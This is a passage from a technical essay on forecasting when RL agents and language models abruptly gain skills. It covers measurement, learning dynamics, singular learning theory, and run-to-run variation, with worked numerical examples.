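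Even when both conditions hold, small errors in measurement can make a forecast much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent fails 30 percent of single steps after 10 million games and 15 percent after 40 million. If its error rate keeps halving each time the number of games quadruples, it will complete half of all 20-step tasks after about 780 million games. If the second measurement had been 14 percent, the same calculation would give about 520 million. Even with 5,000 single steps tested, that measurement would have a standard error of half a percentage point. Both calculations also assume that the error rate keeps following the same curve.

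An average over steps can also hide the one step that limits the agent. Suppose an agent performs 19 steps correctly 99 percent of the time, but the remaining step only 1 percent of the time. Its average is 94 percent. Raising this to the 20th power gives an estimated success rate of about 30 percent on the whole task, but the true rate is 0.8 percent. The forecaster would see the problem in a list of success rates for each step.

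Whether there is gradual progress to measure also depends on how the agent learns. A language model in ordinary pretraining gets a correction for every token, so it can improve on single tokens even while it gets no complete answers right. An agent that earns a reward only for completing all 20 steps gets no feedback on single steps. If it succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time, a batch of 1,000 games contains less than one complete success on average, so the learning algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce. The success rate per step may then stay flat too, in which case the agent's behaviour shows no gradual progress on any measure.

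A jump that disappears under a smoother measure can still be real for the people who use the agent. Imagine a robot that assembles pumps in 20 steps, where one mistake makes the pump worthless. When its success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, the number of working pumps in every hundred rises from 12 to 82. The earlier improvement from 50 to 80 percent produced almost no working pumps, so the factory's owner would be right to call the later change sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences. The success rate per step is useful for predicting when the robot will become worth buying, but the owner still needs to know how many pumps work.

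### Choosing the measures before training

The procedure below uses ramps in hide-and-seek as its example, because a forecaster could have thought of that strategy in advance.

1. Name the skill precisely enough for two people to score the same recording in the same way. For example, a seeker succeeds if it enters a closed fort by climbing a ramp before the game ends.

2. Score partial success, and keep the parts separate. The seeker has to grab a ramp, bring it to the wall, climb it and get inside. For each part, record how often the seeker succeeds once it has completed the part before. Distances are useful too, such as how close the ramp gets to the wall. If a part needs a cutoff, try several, since *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends measuring accuracy at more than one threshold. Choose all of this before the run, because somebody who tries 40 measures afterwards will probably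 find one that seems to have predicted the jump.

3. Run enough test games to see rare successes. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the forecaster needs about three divided by the success rate. For the 20-step task at 70 percent per step, that is about 3,750 games. By the same rule, no successes in 100 games shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 percent. If the agent hardly ever reaches the later parts, start some test games from positions where the earlier parts are already complete, and report those results separately.

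4. Test every checkpoint against the same opponents. These can be frozen copies from earlier runs or simple hand-written programs, such as a hider that always builds the same fort. Include opponents of different strengths. An agent that scores 0.1 percent against the strongest needs about 3,000 games to show any success, but it will score 50 percent against one rated 1,200 points lower, where progress is much easier to see. Look at the result against each opponent as well as the overall rating, because an agent can learn to beat one style of play while getting worse against another.

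5. Report the raw success rate on the whole skill next to the partial scores, with the number of test games, and plot it against the game count on a linear axis as well as a logarithmic one. If seekers bring ramps to the wall more and more often but never get inside, the partial scores will keep rising while the raw rate stays at zero.

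## Finding out what holds a skill back

Even a well-chosen measure can stay at zero for millions of games. To predict when it will rise, a forecaster needs to know what is holding the skill back. The agent may not have discovered the skill by chance yet, or it may succeed so rarely that training barely reinforces the right moves. Another skill may be preventing the agent from learning this one. The skill may also depend on one that the agent hasn't learned, or on something the opponent doesn't do yet. A forecaster can predict some of these delays quite well and others hardly at all.

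### The first lucky game

An agent that earns a reward only for complete success has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by accident. If it has the same probability p of succeeding in each game, the first success takes 1/p games on average. The probability of at least one success in n games is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose p, the chance of success in each game, is one in a million. The average wait for a success is then a million games, but one run in 20 succeeds within about 51,000 games, and one in 20 has still not succeeded after 3 million. The agents in these runs are equally skilled, so no measurement could identify which will succeed early, but a forecaster who knows p can still give the odds of success within a given number of games.

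A forecaster can often estimate p before the agent's first success by measuring each part of the skill separately. Suppose a skill has four parts, and the agent gets through each one 5 percent of the time once it has completed the part before. Then p is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. A few thousand test games are enough to measure each 5 percent rate, if they start from positions where the earlier parts are already complete. But small errors in the rates multiply, so if the true rates are all 4 percent, the average wait for a success is 2.4 times as long. The positions the forecaster sets up may also be easier than those the agent would reach by itself.

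When agents play more games in parallel, their first success comes after fewer hours and gradient steps, but not after fewer games. Baker and colleagues' batch-size results fit this pattern, but they don't prove that the skill was held back until a chance first success, because McCandlish and colleagues' formula predicts nearly the same pattern for any batch well below the critical size.

A more direct test is to start some training games one or two moves from success. If the agent soon learns the skill from there, and then from further back, it had been succeeding too rarely to learn.

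### A weak signal that strengthens itself

A single success rarely teaches an agent much. The smallest possible example shows what happens next. An agent chooses between two actions, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. Its network has a single parameter θ, called a logit, which sets the probability of the right action:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, adjust the parameters in the direction that increases the average reward. Here the average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1−p). So θ rises at a rate of c·p(1−p), where c depends on the learning rate. To get the change in p, multiply by the slope again:

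$$\frac{dp}{dt}=c\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When p is small, learning is slow for two reasons. The agent rarely tries the right action, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. And when it does adjust θ, p barely changes. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula, with c equal to 2, as part of a larger model.

The time needed to get from one value of p to another is the difference between the values of F(p)/c at the two points, where

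$$F(p)=\frac{1}{1-p}-\frac{1}{p}+2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Success rate rises from | To | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 905/c |
| 1% | 10% | 95/c |
| 10% | 90% | 27/c |

An agent that starts at 1 percent therefore spends most of its training below 10 percent, then climbs to 90 percent in less than a third of that time. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it takes about nine times as long to reach 50 percent, and the climb looks even more abrupt.

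Yet the timing is predictable from an early measurement of p, since the remaining wait is roughly 1/(cp) while p is small. By the time the success rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent, nearly half the wait for 50 percent is over, although the curve still looks flat. If the doubling took 50,000 gradient steps, the formula predicts that the agent will reach 50 percent after another 55,000. However, small measurement errors can change the forecast considerably. With 10,000 test games, a rate of 1 percent has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and a first reading of 1.1 percent would have raised the forecast to 67,000 steps.

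If somebody shows the agent the right action every time, the agent no longer has to find it, and one factor of p disappears from the formula. The rise from 1 to 10 percent then takes 2.5/c, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 13/c, so there is no plateau. Schaul and colleagues found the same contrast in their larger model. A forecaster can therefore test whether finding the right action is what holds a skill back by letting a copy of the agent imitate a few recorded successes and then returning it to ordinary training. If imitation raises the success rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, the remaining wait should shrink to about a ninth. A much smaller reduction in the wait would mean that something else is holding the skill back.

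Training logs can show how weak the signal is. Some algorithms make several attempts at the same problem and learn from the differences between them, so a group in which every attempt fails teaches the agent nothing. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tracked the share of such groups in a task with rare rewards, using 32 attempts per group, and found that most groups carried no signal early in training. If attempts are independent, about 97 percent of groups fail entirely when p, the chance of success, is 0.1 percent, 72 percent when it is 1 percent, and 3 percent when it is 10 percent.

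### Where the simple formula fails

With more than two actions, the probability of the best one can fall before it rises. Suppose the best action earns a reward of 1 and the agent picks it 1 percent of the time. A decent action earns 0.9, and the agent picks it 80 percent of the time. A third action earns nothing. Training quickly makes the decent action more common, at first at the expense of both other actions. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and show that escape can be exponentially slow. A forecaster who measured the best action's probability twice early in training and extrapolated the decline would conclude that the agent will never learn it.

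Mathematical guarantees don't help much either. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that after t steps, the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. If c is 1 percent, the agent is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the best reward after 500,000 steps. In the two-action example, at the same learning rate, the agent gets that close in about 150 steps. The guarantee also has to cover much harder problems, so it is far too loose to use as a forecast.

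In many tasks the agent has to hit a narrow target, and the time it takes to learn this depends strongly on how far away it starts. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that picks one number per game, such as the angle of a throw, and varies its picks randomly around a current favourite. If the reward rises gradually towards the target, starting ten times further away adds only a little to the learning time, but if the agent gets a noticeable reward only near the target, the learning time grows exponentially with the starting distance.

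They measure the distance in widths, where one width combines the size of the target with the spread of the agent's picks. According to their formula, an agent that starts four widths away takes about 16 times as long to get within one width as an agent that starts three widths away. Starting from five widths takes about 54 times as long as starting from four. At four widths, underestimating the distance by a tenth would make the forecast too short by a factor of about four.

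The agent may also never learn. When Vastola and colleagues added a penalty for effort, doing almost nothing became a stable policy, and agents that started near it stayed there. From the outside, this looks just like a long plateau. More random exploration can get the agent out, because it widens the range in which the agent sometimes hits the target. But in their simulations, agents got stuck if exploration decreased too early, so a forecaster who tries this test should keep exploration up until the success rate has clearly risen.

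Practical algorithms often rescale the reward signal or the size of each step, which changes the shape of the curve. So before relying on the two-action formula, it makes sense to check whether it would have predicted when one of the agent's existing skills first appeared.

### One reward for many decisions

Games usually involve more than one choice. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) solves a model in which the agent makes T choices in a row, each between two actions such as left and right. Before each choice, the agent sees a long list of random numbers, and a hidden rule uses them to determine which action is correct. The agent's network, a weighted sum of these numbers, is about the simplest possible. The agent earns a reward only if all T choices are correct. Unlike in a real game, its choices don't affect what it sees next.

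With enough inputs, the randomness averages out and two equations describe the whole course of training. The equations closely match a simulation with 900 inputs. With 12 choices per game, the average reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

This happens because the speed at which the agent's weights line up with the hidden rule contains the factor

$$P^{T-1}$$

where P is the probability of getting a single choice right. An untrained agent guesses, so P is one-half, and with 12 choices the factor is 1/2,048. Every extra choice halves it. Once P reaches 60 percent, the factor is seven times its starting value, and at 90 percent it is more than 600 times. A little progress therefore makes further progress much faster. When the same simple network learns from correct answers instead of rewards, it has no plateau.

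Since P rises before the reward does, scoring single choices would reveal the approaching jump, as in the 20-step task.

Patel and colleagues also changed how the agent earns its reward. A penalty for failing gives the agent something to learn from at once, which shortens the plateau. But with 13 choices and a large enough penalty, a second stable outcome appears in which the agent performs badly, and most agents end up there. Even a penalty slightly below that level slows later learning. Rewarding the agent for getting only some of the 13 choices right also speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy.

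They found the same trade-off in a modified version of Bossfight, a video game in which the agent dodges projectiles and wins by surviving long enough. Agents with four lives learned sooner than agents with one, but those with one eventually played better. Results in Pong were similar. So relaxing the reward is a good way to test whether its strictness causes a plateau. Earlier improvement would confirm that it does, but the relaxed run is a poor predictor of the agent's final skill.

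### One skill crowds out another

An agent's skills usually share a network, so an update that improves one can damage another. Schaul and colleagues showed how this creates plateaus. Their agent meets two situations, with two possible actions in each. Action A is right in one situation and action B in the other. Most of the parameters belong to one situation only, but a shared parameter makes A more likely in both. Call the success rates in the two situations J₁ and J₂, and write g₁ for J₁(1−J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1−J₂). Then

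$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=2g_1^2-g_1g_2$$

and the equation for J₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. The first term is the two-action formula. The second is the damage done by learning the other skill.

Suppose the agent starts with success rates of 10 and 30 percent. For the weaker skill, the first term is 0.016 and the second is 0.019, so the skill gets worse. Solving the equations step by step shows that its success rate drops to about 7 percent and recovers only after the stronger skill has reached about 85 percent. Someone who measured only the weaker skill and applied the two-action formula would predict a steady rise from the start.

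Schaul and colleagues also tried larger versions. With eight situations, agents typically learned about three skills before the first plateau and most of the others one at a time. The time needed to overcome a plateau grew exponentially from one to the next. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the last skills have been declining the longest and so start from the lowest success rates.

The sign of interference is that a skill stalls or gets worse while another improves, then recovers once the other has levelled off. This pattern shows up only in separate curves for each skill and each run. Averaging over runs blurs the plateaus, since they come at different times. Schaul and colleagues recommend two kinds of experiment to confirm the cause. One trains a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data, which removes the competition. The other keeps the agent's weakness from limiting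 what it sees, for instance by mixing in random actions. If the plateau disappears, interference probably caused it.

They also point out that many complex agents show no such plateaus, possibly because standard techniques for stabilising training happen to prevent them. Where interference does occur, a forecast has to account for all the competing skills. Which skill wins depends partly on each skill's starting success rate and how often the agent needs it.

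### Waiting for a prerequisite

Skills can also help each other, in which case a missing skill causes the delay. A seeker can't enter a fort over a ramp until it can both move ramps and climb them. A skill that combines others can't appear until the last of them has, so it tends to appear later than a typical one of its parts. If three prerequisites each have a 50 percent chance of appearing within 100 million games, independently of one another, there is only a 12.5 percent chance that all three will. For all three to have a 50 percent chance of appearing, each would need a chance of about 79 percent.

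The agent may even get worse at a skill while it is still learning the prerequisites. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses a chain of situations where what the agent learns in each one depends on what it has learned in earlier ones. The parameter for the best action in a later situation keeps falling until the agent has made enough progress earlier in the chain. By then the agent hardly ever tries that action, and learning it takes much longer than it would have at the beginning.

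*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies prerequisites in a small transformer that can already do single steps of a calculation and has to learn to chain them. The transformer trains on problems of different lengths and earns a reward only for a correct final answer. The paper's theory predicts that if each length is only a few times the one before, the transformer moves smoothly from short problems to long ones. If the ratio is much larger, it should master one length, score near zero on the next for a long time, and then learn it quickly.

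To see why, suppose the agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It then solves 59 percent of 5-step problems but only 0.9 percent of 45-step problems. At 99 percent per step, it solves 95 percent of the short ones and 64 percent of the long ones. The long problems take off when the short ones are nearly perfect, but by that time the short ones produce few errors and so little further learning. A problem of intermediate length would keep the agent improving in between. (In the theory, long problems are harder still, because the agent has more steps to confuse with one another.)

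The training results largely matched the theory. When the agent trained on problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps, progress on each length soon led to progress on the next. When it trained on only 5 and 35 steps, its score on the 35-step problems stayed near zero. Huang and colleagues also trained language models to multiply. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 gradient steps when trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers, but scored zero for all 1,000 gradient steps when trained only on 5-digit numbers. In mixtures with large gaps between lengths, the models stayed at zero on the longest numbers.

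A score of zero on the long problems doesn't show how close the agent is to solving them. In the theory, the short problems are more informative, because the agent keeps improving on them after its success rate seems to have levelled off. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent is invisible on most plots, but it removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. A forecaster should therefore plot the failure rate of each prerequisite on a logarithmic axis. Forecasters can test the explanation by adding problems of intermediate length, which should shorten the plateau if the explanation is right. How well this applies to games is uncertain, because Huang and colleagues' problems differ only in length, while a strategy such as box surfing combines different abilities.

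### Waiting for the opponent

In self-play, a strategy can be useless until the other side changes its behavior. In hide-and-seek, for example, seekers gain nothing from ramps while the hiders stand in the open, and hiders gain nothing from locking ramps until the seekers use them. Competing agents thus create a sequence of problems for each other, which researchers call an autocurriculum.

The pressure to learn a counter-strategy builds up gradually. Suppose hiders build forts in a share q of games, and ramps are useful only in those games. The two-action formula then becomes

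$$\frac{dp}{dt}=c\,q\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

As long as q is zero, nothing makes ramp use more likely. If carrying ramps also takes time that seekers could spend chasing, they will learn to avoid it. Their probability of using a ramp well might fall from 1 to 0.1 percent before the first forts appear, and they would then need about nine times as long to reach 50 percent as they would have from 1 percent.

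A forecast for a counter-strategy should count from when the strategy it counters appears. "About 75 million games after forts" is a better forecast of ramp use than "at 100 million games" because it remains useful if the forts come late. Predicting the date of a strategy late in the chain requires adding up all the gaps before it, along with their errors. If each of the five gaps in hide-and-seek varied by 30 percent from run to run, the date of the first fort would have a standard deviation of 7.5 million games. For the last strategy, locking all the boxes, the standard deviation would be 88 million games if the gaps varied independently, mostly because of the long wait for box surfing, and 137 million if slow runs were slow at every stage.

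The sequence of skills can also stop early. In the arenas where hiders ran away with boxes instead of building forts, seekers had no reason to use ramps, and the later skills never appeared.

Freezing the opponent lets a forecaster study one link at a time. The forecaster could take hiders that have just learned to build forts, stop training them, and train only the seekers. If ramp use again takes about 75 million games, the delay comes from the seekers' own learning, and measuring how often they get over a wall should help to predict it. If it takes far fewer games, the original delay probably came from forts being rare. As a check, the forecaster could also train seekers against hiders that never build forts, since those seekers should not learn to use ramps at all. But a frozen opponent can't adapt, so the seekers may find tricks that work only against those hiders.

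### When the training settings are to blame

Some plateaus come from the training settings rather than the skill. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) traces plateaus in PPO to updates that are too large for the amount of noise in the data. The policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. Changing the step size during training was enough to cause a plateau or end one. Standard setups stopped improving before ten billion interactions with the game, while one that ran more than a million copies of the game in parallel kept improving up to a trillion.

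Reducing the step size helps to show whether the updates are too large or the signal is weak. An agent whose updates are too large should start improving again, while one with a weak signal should learn even more slowly, because a smaller step means a smaller c. Recording how much the policy changes with each update also helps, since the change is small when the signal is weak and large when the step size is too large.

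Training an agent to imitate complete successes separates the causes less well, because it helps whether the agent lacks luck, signal or a prerequisite. It may also shorten the delay that singular learning theory attributes to the complexity of the better policy. Letting the agent practise one part of the skill is more informative. If one group of seekers practises climbing ramps, another practises carrying them, and only the first group then learns early how to enter forts, climbing was the bottleneck, and the success rate at climbing is the thing to measure in ordinary runs.

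## Estimating the onset from repeated runs

A forecaster who knows what holds a skill back still has to estimate when the agent will learn it, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can learn it at different times. The obvious approach is to train the agent several times and record the onset in each run. If 12 of 20 runs have the skill by 400,000 episodes, a new run with the same settings has roughly a 60 percent chance of learning it by then. Repeating this calculation for every number of episodes estimates the probability distribution over the onset.

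Repeated runs also show how much the timing depends on the settings and how much on chance. Elliott and colleagues found a jump that came at nearly the same time in every run with the same settings. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, whether an agent learned the skill at all often depended on the random seed.

### Twelve versions of the cheese game

Elliott and colleagues varied two settings of the mouse's game. The first, α, is the share of games in which the cheese can be anywhere. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner. The second, γ, controls how fast the reward shrinks with each move. A mouse that reaches the cheese on move T earns γ to the power T − 1. At γ = 0.98, a 10-move route gives a reward of 0.83 and a 20-move route gives 0.68. At γ = 0.99, the same routes give 0.91 and 0.83, so the mouse gains less from a shortcut.

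The experiment covered all twelve combinations of four values of α (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and three of γ (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99), with 14 or 15 agents trained on each. Each gradient step used 9,600 games, and a full run lasted 8,138 steps, or about 78 million games. A run took only about three hours on one graphics card, which made it practical to train many agents.

In phase 1, the mouse moves up and left at random. In phase 2a, it takes a shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese; in phase 2b, it goes to the corner by way of the cheese; and in phase 3, it goes directly to the cheese. The long plateaus were in phases 1 and 2b. A program compared the agent's move probabilities with the ideal policy for each phase and counted a phase as reached when the distance between them fell below 15 percent of the maximum.

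That cutoff affects the dates. With cutoffs between 12 and 16 percent, the gap between phases 1 and 2b, counted in checkpoints, stayed within 10 percent of its standard value. At 8.5 percent the gap was 43 percent longer, and above 16 percent the program detected phase 2b too early.

The agents entered phase 1 early in training whatever the settings. They took longer to reach phase 2b when γ was higher. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, they went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped phase 2b.

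### A theory of when the policy should change

Elliott and colleagues explain the jumps with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, in which many different parameter values produce the same behaviour. They extended the theory from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning.

The theory describes an idealised learner that takes no gradient steps. Instead of training one network, it considers every possible network and gives each one a weight. After n episodes, a network's weight is proportional to

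$$e^{-nG}$$

where G is the network's regret, the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best possible. (The learner has to estimate G from the episodes.) A policy's total weight is the sum over all the networks that produce it, or nearly do. A policy can therefore have a high total weight because it is good or because a great many networks produce it.

As n grows, even a small extra regret makes a network's weight negligible, so only networks within about 1/n of the policy's own regret still count. The volume of such networks shrinks roughly as

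$$n^{-\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how complex the policy is. If a policy needs exact values for 100 parameters and works with any values of the others, its LLC is typically 50. A simpler policy needs fewer exact values, so the volume shrinks more slowly.

Multiplying the two expressions gives the policy's total weight. Its negative logarithm is called the free energy:

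$$F = nG + \lambda\log n$$

The policy with the lowest free energy has the most weight. When n is small, the complexity term can favour a simple but mediocre policy. Because n grows much faster than its logarithm, the better policy wins in the end. The two policies are level at the critical sample size n*, where their free energies are equal:

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

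Here δλ is the extra complexity of the better policy and δG is the regret it removes.

To estimate the LLC, Elliott and colleagues took a checkpoint, let its parameters wander randomly nearby, and measured how much the regret rose on average. It rises more for a complex policy, since small changes break it more easily. This took about five hours of computing per checkpoint, longer than an entire training run. They did it for 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98:

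| Phase | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | 329 | 85 |

At each change of phase, the LLC rose sharply as the regret fell, which is what the theory predicts.

The move from phase 1 to phase 2b adds 98 to the LLC. If it removes 0.01 of regret, n* is 98/0.01, or 9,800, times its own natural logarithm. We can solve this by repeated substitution. A first guess of 100,000 has a logarithm of 11.5, which gives 113,000. Substituting 113,000 gives 114,000, and further repeats stay at about that value. If the move removes 0.02 of regret instead, n* is about 53,000.

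The change is abrupt. In the first example, the two policies have equal weight at 114,000 episodes, but after 1 percent more episodes, the better one has more than 30,000 times the weight of the other. Someone who knew δλ and δG could predict the timing precisely, but an error in δλ causes an almost proportional error in n*. If the LLC of phase 2b were one standard deviation lower, n* would be about 55,000, and if it were one standard deviation higher, n* would be about 175,000.

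### How far the real runs follow the theory

There is no method yet for converting the idealised learner's n into gradient steps. Counting games doesn't work, because at 9,600 games per step, 114,000 games would take about 12 steps, but the real agents needed about a thousand with these settings.

The example assumed a regret of 0.01. Averaged over all starting positions, the ideal phase 2b policy actually removes roughly 0.14 of regret at these settings. That puts n* at about 6,000 games, which is less than a single batch and makes the mismatch worse.

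The scale of the rewards is one obstacle to any conversion. Doubling every reward would double δG and roughly halve n*, but it would hardly change the real training, because Elliott and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that divides its steps by the typical size of the gradients.

The theory also seems to predict the wrong order of events. Moving from phase 2b to phase 3 adds about 203 to the LLC but removes roughly 0.37 of regret, so the critical sample size for this move is only about 4,600. The idealised learner would therefore put more weight on phase 3 than on phase 2b before it put more weight on phase 2b than on phase 1, and it would go straight from phase 1 to phase 3. But 23 of the 25 runs went through all three phases. Rescaling the rewards can't fix this, since it changes both values of δG by the same factor. A likely reason for the mismatch is that gradient descent changes a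 network a little at a time and passes through the phases in between, while the idealised learner can move its weight anywhere. The LLC estimates are noisy, so this doesn't decisively refute the theory, but it is a good reason not to use the formula for n* to estimate when a jump will happen.

Elliott and colleagues use the theory only to predict qualitatively that regret falls in steps while complexity rises. Even for the idealised learner, the formula ignores smaller terms, and for policies that aren't optimal it depends on a technical condition that has to be checked in each case.

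### A formula fitted to the runs

Elliott and colleagues also tried to predict the onset of phase 2b directly from the settings, without using the theory. The best fit was

$$\text{steps}=-180.2+687.9\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of moves ahead that matter to the agent: 33, 50 or 100 for the three values of γ. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives −180.2 + 412.7 + 755, or about 988 gradient steps. The other combinations come out as follows:

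| | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | 598 | 850 | 1,605 |
| α = 0.5 | 667 | 919 | 1,674 |
| α = 0.6 | 736 | 988 | Phase skipped |
| α = 0.7 | 805 | 1,056, but some runs skip the phase | Phase skipped |

The formula accounts for 99.3 percent of the variation in the onsets, and its worst relative error is 9.1 percent. This is the clearest case so far in which the settings determine when an agent's policy jumps. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the policy should jump after about 900 to 1,080 steps, so chance has little effect on the timing.

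However, Elliott and colleagues fitted the formula to the same runs they used to measure its errors. A fair test would be to predict the onset for a new combination of α and γ before training. For α = 0.45 and γ = 0.985, the formula gives about 1,136 steps. The 99.3 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because runs with γ = 0.99 took so much longer than the others that almost any formula with the right dependence on γ would score well.

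Outside the range of the experiments, the formula can predict events that don't happen. If the cheese is always placed at random (α = 1), the agent has no reason to prefer the corner and never goes through phases 1 and 2b, yet the formula predicts that it will enter phase 2b after 1,263 steps at γ = 0.98. Within that range, the formula also predicts an onset of phase 2b for the two combinations where no run entered it. A forecaster therefore needs to predict whether a phase will occur as well as when.

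The formula is also inconsistent with the theory on the effect of α. Elliott and colleagues point out that a higher α makes leaving phase 1 more rewarding, so the change should happen earlier. In the fitted formula, each increase of 0.1 in α delays it by 69 steps. The fit may therefore be useful for similar versions of this game, but it doesn't confirm the theory's account of what determines the timing of the change.

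### When the seed decides

The evidence that luck can matter much more comes from language models. For their addition task, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They changed the size by varying either the number of layers, from 1 to 12, or the width of each layer. A run counted as successful if the network got more than 20 percent of the 40-digit sums exactly right.

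The smallest networks all failed. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at 3 layers, or at 2 attention heads per layer in the experiments on width, but the most common score jumped from low to high only at a larger size. So some runs can learn a skill at a size well below the one at which most runs learn it. A developer who trains one network of each size would probably overestimate the minimum size needed.

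In a similar experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues trained networks from 250 seeds at each size and plotted accuracy against network size for each seed. With the same data and settings, accuracy jumped for seed 93 but rose steadily for seed 205. As the networks got wider, average accuracy fell before it rose again. Accuracy among successful runs kept improving, so the average fell because runs were less likely to succeed.

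Adding capacity can make runs differ more. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks to turn statements into questions. The 3-layer networks clustered around 70 percent accuracy on a test of the correct grammatical rule. Most 6-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned a wrong rule and applied it consistently.

These scores all come from finished runs. The best evidence on timing within a run is the random onsets in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. It studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Some of the smaller ones had not learned it when training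 ended at 143,000 steps.

The mouse experiments fit this picture better than the formula's small errors suggest. In most combinations of settings, every seed produced the same sequence of phases at about the same time. At α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98, between settings where runs enter phase 2b and settings where they skip it, whether a run entered the phase depended on the seed. Luck may therefore matter a lot near a boundary between two outcomes but little where the settings clearly favour one. Three seeds are too few to tell whether a skill such as ramp use in hide-and-seek is near such a boundary.

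### Why an average can look smooth when every run jumps

Suppose every run either learns a skill and scores 90 percent, or fails and scores 5 percent. As networks get larger, the share of runs that succeed rises steadily:

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises by the same amount each time, although no run scores near 39 or 56 percent. The most common score jumps by 85 points. Someone who trains a single network of each size will most likely see this jump instead of the steady rise that appears when averaging over hundreds.

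Averaging runs that jump at different times can make the improvement look gradual. Suppose ten runs each go from 0 to 100 percent within a million games, the first after 10 million games, the next after 20 million, and so on up to 100 million. Their average rises by 10 percentage points every 10 million games. With thousands of runs and evenly spread onsets, the average would rise in almost a straight line.

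At any game count, the average of the runs' curves equals the share of runs that already have the skill, so it is the forecast distribution. Its slope shows how widely the onsets are spread, not how fast a single run learns. Shifting the curves so that their onsets line up before averaging them shows how fast a single run learns.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A simple rule applies to the range of onsets. If n runs have each shown the skill, the next onset is equally likely to take any place in the order of all n + 1. The chance that it falls between the earliest and the latest so far is therefore

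$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the new run has the same settings.

| Runs | Chance that the next onset falls within the range so far | Standard error of a 50% success share | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 29 points | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 22 points | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 16 points | 35% |
| 25 | 92% | 10 points | 7% |
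| 100 | 98% | 5 points | 0.003% |

Three runs show little more than whether the onset varies a lot. Ten runs give a usable range for a skill that every run learns. If some runs may fail or skip a stage, 25 is a more sensible minimum. Estimating the share of runs that succeed to within a few percentage points takes hundreds of runs, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

A forecaster can reasonably start with five to ten runs and look at the individual onsets. If the onsets are close together, more runs add little, and the forecaster can use the remaining compute on other settings. If they form two groups, or some runs fail, the forecaster needs more runs at the same settings.

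Binary search can find each onset without testing every checkpoint. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* needed only about eight tests per onset. It tested a middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half had to contain the onset, and so on. This works only if the agent keeps a skill once it has learned it. The paper checked this for its language models, but in self-play an agent may drop a strategy when its opponent learns to counter it.

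### Runs that never show the skill

Some runs will end before the skill appears. Statisticians call such data censored, because the forecaster knows only that the onset, if there is one, comes after the end of the run. Leaving these runs out makes the onset look earlier and more certain than it is. Using the final game count as their onset is also wrong, because the true onset may come much later or never.

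The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, correctly accounts for runs that end before the agent learns the skill. Each time an agent learns the skill, the method multiplies the estimated share of runs without it by (r−1)/r, where r is the number of runs still training without the skill just before that onset. A run that stops early counts toward r until it stops.

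Suppose that ten runs have a budget of 200 million games each. Six learn the skill, one crashes and three reach the end without it (the figures are invented):

| Games (millions) | Event | Runs without the skill just before | Estimated share without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Onset | 10 | 90% |
| 75 | Onset | 9 | 80% |
| 80 | Onset | 8 | 70% |
| 95 | Onset | 7 | 60% |
| 100 | Crash | 6 | 60% |
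| 120 | Onset | 5 | 48% |
| 150 | Onset | 4 | 36% |
| 200 | Budget ends | 3 | 36% |

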